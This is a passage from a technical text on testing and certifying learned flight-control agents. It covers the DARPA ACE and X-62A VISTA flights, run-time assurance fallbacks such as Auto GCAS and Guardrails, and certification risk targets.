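The ACE agents learned to dogfight in billions of simulated engagements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. They regularly beat human pilots in the simulator, but the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. The developers added structural limits before the agents flew a real aircraft.

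AFRL counts 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. Its own agents fought beyond visual range and the ACE agents practised dogfights, both against simulated opponents. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations, without saying what they were.

In September 2023 the agents flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. They began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, where the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from a collision. Officials have not said whether the agents or the human pilot won.

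Kohler counts 21 test flights, which Defense News (2024) dates between December 2022 and September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine, however, puts all 21 before the dogfights. The demonstrations continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE* programme page. In May 2024, an agent flew Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

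### What the absence of takeovers shows

The two pilots aboard never had to take over, according to Defense News. Kohler claims only that nobody had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. An automatic trip disengages the agent without any action by the pilot, so both statements could be true however often the trips intervened. The X-62A reports give no count of trips. They also give no figure comparable to the acceptance rate for the quadrotor that followed a ground vehicle, which showed that the learned controller had hardly flown the drone at all.

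Even if nothing intervened in any of the 21 flights, the formula for counting test runs would show only that the probability of an intervention per flight was below about 13%, with 95% confidence. This bound does not really apply, because the agents kept changing. Four developers supplied agents for the first ACE flights alone, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights.

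The flights tested the agents with real air, delays and airframe responses, which a simulator can only approximate. They also showed that a trusted layer can let engineers try unproven agents on a full-sized fighter. Gray classed every test as "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally, but his judgement applies to the agent together with the trips, the safety pilots and the test plan.

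A test plan can remove many dangers before take-off. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a proposed formation flight under neural network control. The test plan keeps the aircraft in an altitude band where it cannot hit terrain, excludes hostile aircraft, and requires engineers to simulate every scenario first. These precautions are sensible, but a successful flight under them gives little evidence of how an agent would perform when flying low over hills.

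### A fallback that is already in service

The F-16 fleet already has an automatic fallback for flying low, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) mentioned in the section on the Simplex architecture. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a roll-and-pull recovery now, and compares this path with the terrain. The pilot keeps control until the margin by which the recovery would clear the ground is about to run out. The system then performs the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

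Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 600 feet per second, and needs 1.5 seconds to roll level before it can pull up at 5 g. These are illustrative round numbers, not figures from the real system. The aircraft loses 450 feet during the roll and about 370 feet during the pull-up, so the system has to act at about 820 feet above flat ground, plus a margin for errors. A pilot who levels off at 1,000 feet may never notice the system. If it acted much earlier, it would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, and they might want to switch it off.

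In Simplex terms, Auto GCAS checks whether the aircraft is still inside the recovery region, but it calculates only the path it needs instead of mapping the whole region in advance.

According to the U.S. Air Force, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 flights in tests that ended in 2010. If these were independent trials under representative conditions, they would support a failure probability below about 0.18% per recovery, with 95% confidence. The F-16 fleet began to receive the system in 2014. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September of that year, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of the accidents in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. The count of rescues leaves out any crashes that the system did not prevent, so it does not give a failure rate.

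Engineers built Auto GCAS to protect against pilot error and incapacity, not against a learned controller. The U.S. Air Force describes one rescue in which a trainee had lost consciousness under high g. Unlike an unconscious pilot, a faulty agent might steer toward the ground again as soon as it regained control after the recovery.

A learned agent might also need the fallback much more often. Suppose a recovery fails once in 1,000 attempts. If a pilot needs a recovery every 10,000 flight hours, the crash risk is one in 10 million per hour. If an agent dives too low once an hour, the risk with the same fallback is one in 1,000 per hour. The system's record with human pilots therefore can't be assumed to hold for an agent, even if the system works equally well for both.

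### Sharing control instead of switching

Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler kind of fallback on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, also simulates a fallback manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state, in this case a level turn of up to 180 degrees. From that simulation it calculates a margin m, the closest that the aircraft would come to breaking a limit before it completed the turn. It then blends the pilot's command with the fallback command:

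command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command

λ = e^(−βm)

Here β is a positive number that the designer chooses, and λ is 1 if m is zero or negative. With β = 2, for example, the fallback contributes 5% of the command at a margin of 1.5, 37% at 0.5 and all of it at zero. Unlike the barrier filters in the section on shields, Guardrails does not have to search for the nearest safe command. In the mathematical model, the aircraft stays safe because the fallback has full control by the time the margin reaches zero.

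Over five flights, Singletary and colleagues flew 14 test points with limits on altitude, position and load factor. The pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, he pushed against a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. Near the limits it rose and fell gently as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. A larger λ would have damped this motion, but the team wanted to leave the pilot as much control as possible.

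They report success on all 14 test points, although the load factor briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. In their model, the load factor approaches the commanded value gradually and never overshoots it, so limiting the command should have been enough, but the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way. Under the rule for the heated room, any such excursion would count as a failure. The model also leaves out wind, so the proof gives no probability of a violation in turbulence.

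The pilot in these tests was human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* describes a related filter that steered an aircraft flown by a learned controller away from another aircraft, but only in simulation.

### Flights in 2026

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised the X-62A as a test-bed because it was expensive and did not use real sensors. The second criticism is now out of date, because in April 2026 an agent flying the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company built both the agent and the sensor, and its announcement does not mention failed attempts or interventions. A safety pilot was aboard, according to New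 Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*.

In the same month, the school tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by the user (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). These rules sound like a sandbox, but Kohler does not explain how they work or how often they changed a command. The Aviationist (2026) reported in February that Lockheed Martin has also flown a missile-evasion agent on the X-62A, again with test pilots ready to disengage it.

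In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had also flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, and that the pilot could change between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA plans to use a fleet of these aircraft to test several agents at once.

All these aircraft had pilots aboard, but an uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie flew with learned agents for three hours in July 2023. It had a "multi-layer safety framework" in place of a pilot, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. Much of this work is eventually meant for uncrewed aircraft, where the automatic layers will have to do what safety pilots do now.

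### What certification asks

Test flights like these do not require the certificate that an airliner needs. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said there was no pathway for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning (Breaking Defense, *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, 2024).

Standards bodies have been working on parts of such a pathway. ASTM International published F3269, its standard practice for run-time assurance in aircraft, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It describes how a trusted monitor and a recovery function can keep a complex function within safe limits, as a sandbox does. Following the standard does not guarantee certification, because an aviation authority still has to accept the design for a particular aircraft.

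The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not yet more autonomous ones. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, set up a joint group to draft a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for the process of developing learned components.

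Certification also uses much smaller probabilities than the laboratory studies. Under American and European guidance for large airliners, any failure with catastrophic consequences should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The violation budgets in the Safe-visor papers cover very different lengths of time, so this table converts four of them to a risk per hour, assuming the risk stays constant.

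| Plant | Violation budget | Horizon | Equivalent risk per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.05% | 13.64 hours | 0.004% |
| Heated room | 1% | 6 hours | 0.17% |
| Motor | 0.1% | 7 minutes | 0.85% |
| Quadrotor, one axis | 1% | 1 minute | 45% |

The two cars had a risk budget of 10% for a single manoeuvre of eight steps. Even the road, which has the lowest risk per hour, has a risk budget nearly 40,000 times the airliner target.

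The numbers measure different events, so the comparison is not quite fair. A quadrotor that drifts 51 cm from its vehicle has broken its rule but has not crashed. An aircraft could tolerate a fairly high violation probability if other protections usually kept violations from causing accidents. Suppose an agent leaves its safe set once in 1,000 hours, and an independent fallback then fails once in 1,000 attempts. The risk of an accident is one in a million per hour, still 1,000 times the target.

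The airliner target also covers the whole function, including its sensors, computers and actuators. Engineers estimate the total failure rate by combining the measured rates of these parts. For software, they normally follow a development process instead of assigning a failure rate. The process becomes stricter as the consequences of a failure become more serious, and it links each piece of code to a written requirement. A neural network's weights do not correspond to written requirements. A sandbox could let engineers apply the strict process to the supervisor and the fallback controller, and a less strict one to the network, but only if they can show that those two parts are enough to prevent an accident.

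A smaller risk budget also makes the supervisor more dependent on its noise model. It can calculate a risk of one in a billion as easily as a risk of 1%, but nobody has enough measurements of real gusts to know whether the smaller number is right.
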